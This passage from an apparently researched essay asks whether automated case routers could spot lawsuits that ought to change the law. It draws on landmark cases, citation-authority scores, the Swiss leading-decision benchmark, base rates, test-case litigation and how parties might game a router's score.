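A fixed rule had already sent *Brown* to a three-judge court. At the time, federal law required such a court for any suit seeking an injunction against a state statute alleged to be unconstitutional, and it let the losing side appeal directly to the Supreme Court. Nobody had to decide whether the facts were unusual. The direct appeal mattered because the Kansas judges had no power to overrule *Plessy*, so sending the case to any human judge would not have been enough. Congress abolished most of this procedure in 1976, partly because it took up so much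 of judges' time.

### Ordinary disputes and an odd one

The rule about injunctions would have missed other landmarks, which began as criminal trials or injury claims.

*Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963) began when Florida prosecuted Clarence Gideon for breaking into a pool hall. He couldn't afford a lawyer and asked the trial judge for one. The judge refused because Florida provided lawyers only in capital cases, which *Betts v. Brady* (1942) generally allowed. Gideon replied that the Supreme Court had said he was entitled to one. A machine that checked his claim against the law at the time would have marked it as a mistake. The Supreme Court took up his handwritten petition, appointed a lawyer for him, asked both sides whether it should reconsider *Betts*, and then overruled it.

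*Mapp v. Ohio* (1961) began when Cleveland police, searching for a bombing suspect, forced their way into Dollree Mapp's house and found obscene books and pictures. Her lawyers mainly attacked the obscenity law. The Supreme Court instead held that state courts must exclude evidence from unconstitutional searches, and overruled part of *Wolf v. Colorado* (1949) to do so. Only a civil-liberties group that was not a party to the case had asked the Court to overrule *Wolf*, in a short passage of its brief.

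In *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), something sticking out from a passing train hit a man on a path beside the track, and he lost an arm. The parties disagreed about how careful the railroad had to be. Neither asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Swift v. Tyson* (1842), which let federal courts apply their own general common law in disputes like this one. The Court overruled it anyway, so federal courts now usually have to follow the state's common law in such cases.

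A detector that analyzed the arguments would have found a clear request in *Brown*, a legally mistaken one in *Gideon*, a few sentences in *Mapp* and nothing in *Erie*. The justices themselves introduced the idea in *Erie*, so no analysis of the parties' filings could have found it. The detector could at most have identified that the dispute depended on an old precedent with many critics.

*Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932) had much stranger facts. May Donoghue said she had found the remains of a snail in a bottle of ginger beer at a café in Scotland. A friend had bought the drink, so Donoghue had no contract with the seller. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty to take reasonable care, and that ruling became the basis of much of modern negligence law.

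A novelty detector might well have flagged *Donoghue v. Stevenson* because of the snail, but that would have been a poor reason, since the legal question would have been the same for a piece of broken glass. The facts were also less unusual than they seem. In *Mullen v. Barr* (1929), a Scottish court had rejected claims about dead mice in ginger-beer bottles, so a detector trained on that case might have classified the snail as routine.

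It helps to compare the cases on two kinds of novelty. Surface novelty is how far a case's text or facts differ from those of earlier cases. A case has legal novelty if existing law does not settle its question, or settles it in a way that it no longer should.

| | Low legal novelty | High legal novelty |
|---|---|---|
| **Low surface novelty** | An ordinary rent case under a sound rule | *Brown*, *Gideon*, *Mapp*, *Erie* |
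| **High surface novelty** | The underweight meteorite | *Donoghue* |

Out-of-distribution detection finds the cases in the bottom row, but a court that wants human judges to control legal change needs to find the cases in the right-hand column. Four of the five famous cases would be easy to miss by looking at the facts alone, though five cases can't show what share of all landmark cases look ordinary.

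### Why asking a current model proves little

If asked whether a human judge should see the Kansas complaint, a current language model would almost certainly answer yes, because its training data includes thousands of accounts of how the case ended. Changing the names wouldn't remove much of that hindsight for a case this famous, and neither would instructing the model to ignore everything after 1951.

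*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) gives an example of leakage from a much more obscure appeal, *Hargress v. SSA* (2018). Researchers told a model to use only information from before the decision, but all five of the claims it relied on described the decision itself, and it predicted the result with complete certainty. A method that blocked later court records still predicted the right result, but with 85% confidence. Legal forecasts contained less leakage on average than the study's other tasks, because most of them relied on older precedents. This is somewhat reassuring for routine cases, but not for *Brown*, because its outcome is much better known than its filings.

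*TEMPO* (2026) reports a test in which a model with a cut-off of June 2018 cited a petition from October 2018. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites evidence that models recall past economic figures even when researchers tell them not to use information from after a set date.

Models may also apply law from the wrong period. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from before and after China adopted its Civil Code. Models tended to prefer the newer law even where the older law governed. Hints about which law applied helped substantially, but better general reasoning did not consistently help. A model assessing a complaint from 1951 might therefore consider it strong under a rule that did not exist yet.

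Researchers can avoid hindsight by testing models on undecided cases. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) evaluated four models on every case argued in the US Supreme Court's October 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, though the usual measures overstated their performance. In a test described in the National Law Review, three AI platforms were given the briefs and argument transcript from one Supreme Court case and asked for a decision and each justice's vote. But the justices had already picked these cases out of thousands of petitions, so neither test shows whether a machine could have picked them.

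### Models trained only on old text

A better test would use a model whose training data doesn't reveal the outcome. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one such model, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text from before 1931, including case law. In principle, it could be tested on all five landmark cases without having been trained on text about them, and its training period includes *Plessy* and *Gong Lum*.

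The date filter is imperfect, though. It let through some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, so it might have let through something about *Brown* too. The model's developers also used current Claude models to help train it for conversation, which could pass on modern attitudes. For a test of *Brown*, the training data also stops 20 years too early, before the graduate-school rulings.

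*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a smaller model, TypewriterLM, and measures its surprisal (how improbable a text is under the model) on descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Surprisal rises for events after 1913 but stays fairly flat for a modern comparison model, which suggests that the cut-off mostly works. For more recent cases, *DatedGPT* (2026) offers models with yearly cut-offs, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar family that can follow instructions. A model with a 2020 cut-off could be tested on *Dobbs v. Jackson* (2022), which overruled *Roe v. Wade*.

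No one seems to have published a test of whether any of these models can pick out a case that later changed the law. Existing evaluations measure general ability, how unlikely the models rate later events, or forecasting without hindsight.

A fair back-test of *Brown* would need a model trained on text up to the end of 1950. Researchers would mix the Kansas file with the other cases filed in 1951 and give the model each document in order. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) uses a suitable procedure for modern lawsuits. Its model makes a new forecast after every filing, without access to the document that records the outcome or anything filed later, and compares each case only with cases that courts had resolved before it began. Applied to the Kansas case, this procedure would show whether the score rose on 29 May, when the parents added their claim about segregation itself.

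The researchers would also have to fix in advance how many cases the judges could take. Suppose the router may escalate 5% of all cases, and the test includes 20 landmarks from different years. A router that chose at random would catch one landmark on average and would have a 1.6% chance of catching four or more. Catching four would be decent evidence that the router was doing better than chance, although it would still have missed 16.

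A poor result would be harder to interpret, because it might reflect the model's weakness rather than a flaw in the method. Date-limited models are much weaker than current ones, and Levine and colleagues found that conventional machine transcriptions of old documents gave only 30% of the training benefit of human transcriptions.

A capable model from 1950 might also fail because of the attitudes in its training data. When the South Carolina court ruled, 17 states required segregated schools, and judges had for decades described the practice as reasonable. Levine and colleagues warn that their model reflects the culture and values of the texts it was trained on. If a court in 1951 had asked such a model to decide the Kansas case once by the law and once by justice, it might have ruled for the school board both times.

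## Can past cases be labelled well enough to train a detector of legal significance?

A back-test needs a list of landmark cases. If the list were long enough, a court could also use it to train a classifier on old case files labelled "significant" or "not significant". This classifier would be trained to detect legal significance directly, whereas confidence and novelty scores only sometimes coincide with it. But the classifier would be only as good as its labels, and someone has to decide which cases are significant.

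### Counting citations

The easiest label to compute is the number of later decisions that cite a case. Fowler, Johnson and colleagues (*Network Analysis and the Law*, 2007) collected the citations among 26,681 majority opinions that the US Supreme Court issued between 1791 and 2005. The average opinion had 9.1 citations from later ones, half had five or fewer, and the most-cited had 355. An engineer could label the most-cited 1% as significant and the rest as not significant.

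A simple citation count gives every citation equal weight, even when a judge cites a decision only to reject it. *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy* proposes counting only how often courts at each level follow a precedent, but accepts that counting every citation seems better for measuring relevance in a broad sense. Either count will miss a decision that settles a question so firmly that nobody litigates it again.

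### Hubs and authorities

A network score also takes account of which cases do the citing. Fowler and colleagues used a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg had developed for internet search. Each case gets two scores. Its authority score is high if good hubs cite it, and its hub score is high if it cites good authorities. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if case i cites case j and 0 if it doesn't. The authority scores, x, and hub scores, y, then satisfy:

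λxᵢ = a₁ᵢy₁ + a₂ᵢy₂ + … + aₙᵢyₙ

λyᵢ = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ

Here n is the number of cases, and λ is the same constant for every case. The two definitions depend on each other, so a computer starts with equal scores and recalculates them until they settle.

Take three abortion cases. *Akron* (1983) cites *Roe v. Wade* (1973), and *Thornburgh* (1986) cites both. If every hub score starts at 1, *Roe* has an authority of 2 because two cases cite it, *Akron* has 1 and *Thornburgh* has 0. *Akron* cites only *Roe*, so its hub score becomes 2, while *Thornburgh* cites both and gets 2 + 1 = 3. In the next round, *Roe*'s authority is 2 + 3 = 5 and *Akron*'s is 3. The ratio between them soon settles at about 1.62. Scaling the scores so that their squares add up to 1 gives:

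| Case | Authority | Hub |
|---|---|---|
| *Roe* | 0.85 | 0 |
| *Akron* | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| *Thornburgh* | 0 | 0.85 |

*Thornburgh* has no authority because no later case in the example cites it. The same is true of every case on the day a court decides it.

Authority predicts later citations better than a simple citation count does. In the full network, an increase of one standard deviation in a case's authority rank raised the chance that the Supreme Court would cite it in a given year by 51%, compared with 32% for the same increase in its number of citations. Authority also matches expert opinion fairly well. *The authority of Supreme Court precedent* (Fowler and Jeon, 2008) found that the ten cases with the most authority in 2002 were all on at least one expert list of important decisions. One of them, the free-speech case *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), was already in the top ten when the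 ranking used only decisions from before 1979. A standard reference guide left the case out in 1979 but included it in the 1997 edition.

But the scores also depend on which areas of law the Court is working on at the time. Fowler and colleagues report that 19 of the 20 cases with the most authority in 1955 involved the Commerce Clause, which concerns trade between the states. By 2005, most of the top 20 involved the First Amendment. A detector trained on the 1955 scores, a year after *Brown*, would have learned to associate importance with commerce.

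### How long standing takes

Fowler and Jeon found that cases on experts' lists took an average of 25.5 years to reach their highest authority score, while other cases took 27.2 years. These averages are probably too low, because the data ended in 2002, when some cases' scores were still rising.

*Brown* was one of those. By 2002 it had more authority than any other civil-rights decision since 1953, and *Mapp* and *Gideon* led the criminal cases. But *Brown* rose slowly. Ten years after it was decided, *Roe* had more than twice as much authority as *Brown* had at the same age. Fowler and Jeon explain that *Roe* set a standard for later courts to apply, whereas *Brown* declared separate schools unconstitutional without setting one. Scholars they cite add that *Brown* gained strength from the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and from later cases that applied it.

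### Records of overruling

A list of overruled precedents measures doctrinal change more directly, but the lists are short and differ. Fowler and Jeon cite a total of 252 precedents that the US Supreme Court had overruled. *Large Legal Fictions* uses 279. The National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions* gives an estimate that the Court had overruled its own precedents in 232 cases by 2020. The totals cover different periods, and some count the overruled cases while others count the decisions that overruled them.

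People who compile lists of overruled cases also have to decide what counts as overruling. GPO's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014), a US government list, says there is "a chance here for a difference of opinion". It lists *Brown* as overruling *Gong Lum* and an older school case, but lists *Gayle v. Browder* (1956), about segregated buses, as overruling *Plessy*. The National Constitution Center's *Plessy’s place in the list of Supreme Court decisions* credits *Brown* with overruling *Plessy*, as most people would, although the passage it quotes rejects "separate but equal" only "in the field of public education".

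A label can change years after the decision. The Supreme Court Database, a research dataset, sets out its coding rules in *Formal Alteration of Precedent*. It usually marks a decision as a change in the law only if the majority effectively says that the decision overruled a precedent. The majority in *Braden* (1973) did not say this, but in 1988 the Court announced that *Braden* had overruled a 1948 precedent, so the database now marks it as a change in the law.

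The same rules exclude cases that distinguish a precedent, so the tenant who fell in the shared hallway wouldn't count even though her case narrowed the landlord's rule. A case can also set a new rule without overruling anything. The GPO list doesn't include *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), which set the rules for police questioning, or *Roe* as overruling decisions. It does include several cases in which the Court reheard a dispute and reversed its own ruling from a year or so earlier, such as *Zap v. United States* (1947).

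Overruling data may still help a router in another way. Fowler and Jeon found that the precedents the Court overruled had, at the time, about four times as much authority on average as other cases. A challenge to a much-cited precedent may therefore deserve more attention than a challenge to an obscure one. But many routine cases also depend on much-cited precedents.

### Can software find the overrulings?

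Few courts have a list like the Supreme Court's, so engineers would need software to read old opinions and compile one. *LegalBench* (2023) includes an easy version of this task, in which a model determines whether an excerpt overrules an earlier decision.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, set a harder task. They gave five models the full text of Supreme Court opinions, with a median length of 17,607 words, and asked which cases each opinion had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly for 73.3% of 236 opinions and GPT-5 for 71.2%. GPT-5's accuracy was 82% for opinions since 1954 but only 35% for those before 1882. An answer counted as correct only if it named every overruled case, so the models would have done better at detecting whether an opinion overruled any case. Current models would probably do better on both tasks.

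Milder treatment, such as criticism, is harder to classify. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested models on 239 citations labelled by legal experts. The best model sorted 79.1% of them correctly into five broad groups, and the best result with detailed labels was 67.7%. Only six citations were labelled "overruled", compared with 132 labelled "distinguished", so the overall scores are weak evidence of how well models detect overruling, the treatment that matters most here.

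Professional editors disagree about this too. Lawyers pay for services called citators, which flag precedents that later courts have undermined. LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?* (2019) describes Paul Hellyer's study of 357 citations that at least one of three citators had marked as negative. All three agreed on only 53, or 15%. Agreement across all citations would be higher, because the sample leaves out citations that none of the three marked as negative. Even so, labels from a single service would be very noisy.

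All this software reads the opinion in which a court changed the law, so it could label past cases cheaply but couldn't sort new ones, which don't have an opinion yet.

### The Swiss test

Some courts label their own decisions. The European Court of Human Rights gives each case an importance score from 1 (a key case) to 4. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court selects some of its decisions at the end of the year and publishes them separately as leading decisions. These labels are available much sooner than network scores, and they come from people who know the law well.

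*From Citations to Criticality* (Stern, Kawamura and colleagues, 2024) used the Swiss selection in what seems to be the closest existing test of a significance detector. One aim was to help courts decide which cases to hear sooner or assign to more experienced judges. The paper uses "critical" to mean likely to influence later case law. *One Law, Many Languages* (2023), an earlier benchmark with the same labels, distinguishes this from being merely important.

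The data contained 138,531 decisions in German, French and Italian. Models trained on cases from 2002–2015 and took their final test on cases from 2018–2022. In one task, they had to identify the leading decisions, which made up 950 of the 26,239 test cases with usable facts (3.6%). In another, they sorted leading decisions into four equal levels by a citation score that favours recent cases:

score = citations × (year − 2002 + 1) ÷ (2023 − 2002 + 1)

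A 2012 decision with 44 citations scores 44 × 11/22 = 22, so it ranks below a 2022 decision with 25 citations, which scores about 24.

The models read either the facts of the case or the court's legal reasoning. The scores below are macro-F1, out of 100. In each column, the "best trained model" is the highest-scoring of 13 fairly small models.

| | Leading or not, from facts | Leading or not, from reasoning | Citation level, from facts | Citation level, from reasoning |
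|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 49.1 | 49.2 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Random guessing | 36.2 | 36.0 | 24.1 | 25.7 |
| Best trained model | 58.1 | 70.8 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 16.7 |
| LLaMA-2 | 45.2 | 26.6 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

A program that never predicts a leading decision gets an F1 score of about 98 on ordinary decisions and 0 on leading ones, an average of 49. The best average when predicting from the facts was 58.1, which implies an F1 score of only about 20 on leading decisions. A model would get that score if it found a fifth of the leading decisions and a fifth of the decisions it flagged were leading ones. Predicting the citation level from the facts was hardly better than guessing.

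A router would have even less information, since these facts come from the court's published decision instead of the parties' filings. But Stern and colleagues admit that the task is "somewhat artificial", and a model that fails to predict which decisions a court will publish could still detect a serious challenge to a rule.

The small models trained for the task beat GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 at identifying leading decisions. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because those two had no such training, were tested on only 1,000 validation cases, and are now several generations old. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with current models, which would be cheap to run.

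### Ten landmarks in 100,000 cases

Leading decisions are common compared with landmarks. Suppose a court receives 100,000 cases and 10 of them should change the law. A detector catches 90% of the landmarks and wrongly flags 5% of the other cases, which would be an excellent result by the standard of the Swiss test. It finds 9 landmarks, but it also raises about 5,000 false alarms (5% of 99,990). The share of flags that are right is:

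9 ÷ (9 + 5,000) ≈ 0.18%

The same detector would do much better on the Swiss data, only because its target is less rare there. It would find 855 of the 950 leading decisions and wrongly flag about 1,264 others, so 40% of its flags would be right.

To be useful on landmarks, a detector needs a very low false-alarm rate:

| Ordinary cases wrongly flagged | False alarms | Landmarks found | Flags that are right |
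|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 9 | 0.18% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

The workload in the first row may be more manageable than it looks. If a judge can screen a flagged file in 20 minutes, 5,009 flags take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one judge's working year. Screening all 100,000 files would take 20 times as long. Keeping the judge's attention is a harder problem, because the judge would see about 556 ordinary cases for every landmark and might well stop expecting to find one.

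Because landmark cases are rare, the detector is also hard to train and test. Ten examples are very few to learn from, especially if each changed a different area of law. And if a detector finds 9 out of 10 landmarks in a test, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Courts could pool landmarks from several decades to get more examples, but the older ones would reflect older law.

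### Labels made with hindsight

Waiting for a reputation to settle causes a similar problem. A case decided in 2026 might not reach its peak authority until the 2050s, and a detector trained only on settled reputations would learn from the disputes of a previous generation. But a label doesn't have to be final. A case can pass a threshold for "significant" long before its peak, and the Swiss court makes its selection within about a year. The early citations to *Speiser* were a better guide than the experts' lists. However, quick labels favour decisions that other judges take up at once, and judges were slow to take up *Brown*.

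A case's importance also comes partly from the decision rather than the dispute. If the Supreme Court had decided *Mapp* on the obscenity law, as Mapp's lawyers mainly asked, the same police search and trial file would probably have a different label today. The Swiss models scored higher when given the court's reasoning (70.8) than when given the facts (58.1), which fits this explanation, though the reasoning may simply contain more legal information. Training a detector on such labels could amount to training it to predict what judges will choose to do with a case.

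Judges need a suitable dispute before they can change a rule, so it seems that a detector only has to recognise the opportunity, and that escalating a case is worthwhile even if the judge then leaves the rule alone. The right label for a past case is therefore "a judge could reasonably have changed the law here", which no court records, rather than "the court changed the law".

The most damaging gap in the labels is therefore missed opportunities, cases that could have changed the law but didn't. *Reynolds*, the Topeka segregation suit of 1903, made much the same challenge as *Brown* but lost, so a label based on overruling marks it as unimportant. The same happens to *San Antonio v. Rodriguez*, where a change in the law failed by one vote. If failed challenges outnumber successful ones, the detector learns to treat challenges as routine. Once a router is running, the selective labels problem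 widens this gap.

The best reply is that once a court overrules a precedent, researchers can search for earlier litigants who asked for the same thing and mark their cases as significant too. If 20 people had unsuccessfully challenged each of 250 precedents before the Court overruled it, this would add 5,000 positive examples and make their rarity less of a problem in training. The detector would then learn from *Reynolds* to escalate a case like *Brown*. But the correction works only for rules that courts eventually changed, so if a bad rule survives, every challenge to it stays in the data as a routine loss.

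Engineers could also treat unmarked cases as unknown instead of insignificant. The standard methods for training on such data assume that the marked cases are a random sample of all significant cases. Famous cases are a poor sample because they tend to have had persistent lawyers and receptive judges.

Another option, which avoids hindsight almost entirely, is to have lawyers read old filings without seeing the outcomes and mark the ones that a judge with the power to change the rule ought to see. They would often disagree, so several would have to read each file. If there were ten landmarks in 100,000 cases and each file took 20 minutes, each reader would spend about 3,300 hours per landmark. A court could reduce this by having them read mainly the files in which a party asks for a change in the law, but they would then miss cases like *Erie*, in which nobody asked for one.

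## How can the parties make a case look new or look routine?

The parties write most of the text a router uses, and their aim is to win. Advocates who want to change the law may spend years building a test case, a lawsuit designed to make a court reconsider a rule. A party that benefits from the rule can try to keep the question from coming up. Once a court uses a router, either side may also reword a filing just to influence whether a judge sees it.

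### How the NAACP built its cases

The campaign that led to *Brown* began with a plan to file lawsuits that accepted segregation. Southern states spent far less on Black schools than on white ones, although *Plessy* required equal facilities. In 1931 Nathan Margold, the NAACP's first staff attorney, proposed suing over this gap in spending, according to *NAACP v. Jim Crow*, a history from the American Federation of Teachers. A state that lost would have to pay for two good school systems or let all children attend the same one. A machine could have decided many such cases by applying *Plessy* and comparing budgets.

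Charles Hamilton Houston, who succeeded Margold in 1933, added suits against law schools and other professional schools. A school board could always argue that two primary schools were roughly equal, but a state with no law school for Black students could not argue this. Judges also knew from experience what makes a law school good, and integrating a few adult students was likely to provoke less opposition than integrating young children.

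The NAACP's lawyers chose their plaintiffs carefully. Donald Murray, an Amherst College graduate, met every requirement of the University of Maryland's law school except race, and the school's rejection letter gave race as the reason. Maryland's highest court ordered the school to admit him. Plaintiffs also needed endurance. Lloyd Gaines won a similar case against the University of Missouri in 1938 but disappeared just before classes began, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that the lawyers then looked for candidates who would not disappear. Plaintiffs in the South Carolina suit later lost jobs, homes and even their lives, according to DocsTeach, the teaching site of the US National Archives.

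This kind of selection makes test cases harder for a novelty detector to catch. If Murray had had poor grades, the court could have ruled against him for that reason without addressing race. Lawyers who want a court to decide whether a rule is valid look for a client whose facts give it no other ground for a decision, so a carefully chosen test case may look more ordinary than the average case.

They also used trials to collect evidence for a later appeal. Heman Sweatt, a letter carrier, applied to the University of Texas law school in 1946, and the state responded to his lawsuit by setting up a tiny separate law school. Thurgood Marshall, by then the NAACP's chief lawyer, could have relied on comparing the two schools, but he also called the anthropologist Robert Redfield, who testified that segregation itself makes education worse because it increases suspicion between the races. Sweatt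 lost in the Texas courts, but this testimony was in the record when the Supreme Court ruled for him in 1950.

Shortly after that ruling, Marshall met 43 other lawyers and 14 local NAACP presidents. They decided that every future education suit would attack segregation itself. The NAACP would also sue in several districts, so that unusual facts or a stubborn judge in one place couldn't defeat the whole campaign.

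### The same schools with a different argument

Clarendon County, South Carolina, spent $179 a year on each white pupil and $43 on each Black pupil, and it provided no buses for Black children. When Thurgood Marshall came to argue *Briggs v. Elliott* in November 1950, Judge Waring challenged him to refile it as a direct attack on segregation, according to American Experience's *Mr. Civil Rights*. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Briggs v. Elliott* (1952) records that the complaint claimed both that the Black schools were unequal and that the laws requiring separate schools were unconstitutional.

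The trial court ordered the county to provide equal facilities but refused to abolish segregation, as Judge Parker (1952) later summarised in *Briggs v. Elliott*. Both claims concerned the same schools, so a router that compared only facts couldn't have told them apart. The court could order equal facilities by applying *Plessy*, but the plaintiffs wanted it to abandon *Plessy* and end segregation. Refiling also sent the case to a three-judge court, like the one that heard *Brown* in Kansas.

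James Nabrit, who taught law at Howard University, thought civil-rights lawyers should not invoke *Plessy* even as a fallback, because doing so gave the decision legitimacy. WETA's *James Nabrit Jr. and His Uncompromising Assault on Segregation* (2021) describes his disagreement with Marshall. Nabrit's objection was moral, but a fallback argument could also affect routing. A machine could easily rule for the plaintiffs under existing law by ordering better buildings, then close the case without sending it to a human judge.

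In 1951, pupils at a Black high school in Virginia went on strike to get a new building. The lawyers they contacted agreed to represent them, but in a suit to end segregation. On their own, the pupils would probably have asked for something they were already entitled to under *Plessy*. They would have left out the argument that made the case legally important, like a tenant who writes only that her heating was broken.

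### Test cases since Brown

Advocates of very different causes have used similar methods. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects an individual's right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence. Libertarian lawyers had planned the suit and recruited six residents of Washington, D.C., as plaintiffs. A federal appeals court let only one of them, Dick Heller, continue, because he had applied to register a handgun and the city had refused, correctly under its own law.

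*Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) began when police arrested two men in Houston under a state law against gay sex. Gay-rights lawyers saw a chance to challenge the law. The men pleaded no contest, which left no facts to try, and when the fine turned out to be too small to allow an appeal, their lawyers asked the judge to raise it. The Supreme Court eventually struck down the law and overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986). Courts would probably automate no-contest pleas to minor offences early. The request for a larger fine was a good clue that this case was unusual, but only to someone who understood why a defendant might want one.

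### Settling the dangerous cases

The side that likes the existing rule can plan ahead too. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, distinguishes "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", who fight many similar cases and have little at stake in each. The tenant hurt by a broken stair is a one-shotter, and a company that owns thousands of flats is a repeat player.

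Repeat players can "play for rules", giving up money in one case to get a better rule for later ones. Galanter cites a study of disputes between car manufacturers and their dealers, in which a manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000. Repeat players can also settle the cases they expect to produce a bad rule and fight the ones they expect to win.

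Suppose the tenant claims $20,000, and a judge has a 30% chance of dropping the broken-stair rule. Her claim is worth about $6,000. But the landlord expects 200 similar claims, so losing the rule would cost it about $4 million, and a 30% chance of that is an expected loss of $1.2 million. Any settlement between $6,000 and $1.2 million leaves both sides better off. If the landlord offers her $50,000, she will probably take it, and the rule will stay in place.

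A router could make this strategy easier. Without one, the company has to guess which tenant's case threatens the rule. If the court announces that it is sending a case to a judge because the case may raise an important question, the company knows which one to settle. Judges would then mostly see the challenges that the company was willing to fight. The court could record which escalated cases settle before a hearing and, if several involve the same rule, examine the next case under that rule more closely, but it still couldn't change the rule until someone refused to settle.

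Repeat players also write much of the paperwork. Galanter mentions that they draft the standard contract and build a record before any dispute begins. In an eviction case, the lease, the rent ledger and the notice to leave come from the landlord. If these make up most of the file, the landlord largely determines how familiar the case looks.

All this has limits. Galanter calls the essay speculative and notes that only a small fraction of litigation involves a disagreement about the rules. Employees may also put their own careers ahead of the company's long-run interest. If tenants' lawyers share news of generous settlements, more tenants will sue. An organisation like the NAACP can play for rules on behalf of one-shotters if its plaintiffs are willing to turn down a good offer.

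Predictable procedures may help repeat players most. *Why the "Haves" do not necessarily come out ahead*, which examines a British ombudsman scheme, tentatively suggests that informal dispute resolution is less open to repeat players' influence because its results are less determinate. By that reasoning, a router that applies one formula to every file would be much more open to it.

### Working the machine

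Blass argues in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* that even a perfect copy of a human judge could produce different results, "not because it works differently but because people work it differently". If a judge announced that she always sides with whoever hires a particular expert witness, everyone would try to hire that witness. If lawyers discovered wording that reliably made an automated court admit hearsay, they would put it in every filing, and the rule against hearsay would have little effect.

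Lawyers already tailor arguments to judges and look for favourable courts, as Blass acknowledges. But software that always responds the same way is easier to study than a person. Someone might also try to fool the software by adding legally irrelevant material to a filing to change its score. Better escalation criteria wouldn't prevent this, so a court would need to check for it separately.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game. Its opening example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books.

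The game has two players. The Jury publishes a classifier, f, that accepts or rejects each input. The Contestant has an input, x, and may change it to another, y, at a cost of c(x, y). With acceptance worth 1 and rejection worth −1, the Contestant chooses y to maximise:

f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so the Contestant changes the input only if doing so costs less than 2. The Jury knows this and picks the classifier that, after everyone has responded, will most often give the correct answer for the original input.

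### A tenant who wants a judge and a landlord who doesn't

Suppose a court scores each broken-stair file from 0 to 10 for how seriously it challenges the law, and wants judges to see those whose honest score is above 6. A tenant claiming $20,000 has a 3% chance of winning before the machine and a 20% chance before a judge, so getting a judge is worth 17% of $20,000, or $3,400, to the tenant. Each extra point on the score costs $1,000 in lawyers' time for things like longer arguments and more citations.

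If the court publishes a threshold of 6, any tenant with a lawyer and an honest score above 2.6 will pay to reach it. The court can anticipate this and raise the threshold to 9.4. A tenant with an honest score of 6 would then have to spend $3,400 on 3.4 points, which is no longer worth it, so only tenants with honest scores above 6 will pay.

| Tenant | Honest score | Threshold of 6 | Threshold of 9.4 |
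|---|---|---|---|
| Has a lawyer | 2 | Machine | Machine |
| Has a lawyer | 4 | Pays $2,000 and gets a judge | Machine |
| Has a lawyer | 7 | Judge | Pays $2,400 and gets a judge |
| Has no lawyer | 8 | Judge | Machine |

To guard against gaming, the court set the higher threshold on the assumption that every tenant pads their filing. This sorts the represented tenants correctly, but a tenant with a good case now has to pay $2,400 for padding. The tenant with the strongest challenge, who can't afford a lawyer and filed an honest account, doesn't reach a human judge.

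The landlord wants the case to stay with the machine. It can spend $200 to concede that the stair was broken and the tenant was hurt, which leaves only a familiar lease clause in dispute and lowers the case's score by a point. The tenant paid to raise the score to 9.4, but it is now 8.4 and her money is wasted. The court could prevent this by scoring the case only on the day she files, but then it would ignore later changes, such as the amendment in which the Kansas parents first challenged segregation itself.

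Hardt and colleagues' model has only one Contestant, so their results don't directly cover a fight between two parties. For a single party, they found efficient methods that come as close as desired to the best possible classifier, as long as costs have a fairly simple form. The tenant's cost has such a form because it depends only on the difference between a value for the new file and a value for the old one. For costs in general, even a good approximation is NP-hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction (2026)* adds that, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false, no fast method can always find even a local optimum, which is a rule that small changes can't improve. Both hardness results describe the worst case, and a court with one simple score could ignore them.

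In an experiment on spam data from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimates of how hard it was to game were rough. Some features are hard for a spammer to change. For example, a message meant to spread a malicious link has to include the link. A court could likewise rely on features that a party can't easily fake or remove, such as a conflicting decision from another court.

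The comparison with spam is limited because the model treats every change to the original input as noise, but a change to a lawsuit can be a real improvement. When the NAACP's lawyers refiled *Briggs*, they altered the filing to get a different hearing, and they also raised a question that deserved one. A router that learned to discount all such changes would also discount the ones that good lawyers make to improve a case.

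### When filings become cheap

In the example, gaming the score is expensive because lawyers are expensive. If a language model cuts the price of a point from $1,000 to $50, then $3,400 buys 68 points, far more than the ten on the scale. Every tenant can then reach the maximum score, so no threshold can separate them.

People are already using these tools to go to court. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts. The share involving someone without a lawyer was roughly 11% for about two decades but had reached 16.8% by the 2025 financial year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number with lawyers on both sides stayed about level. *The New Pro Se*, an analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise in the share of plaintiffs without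 lawyers, from 11.33% to 16.94%.

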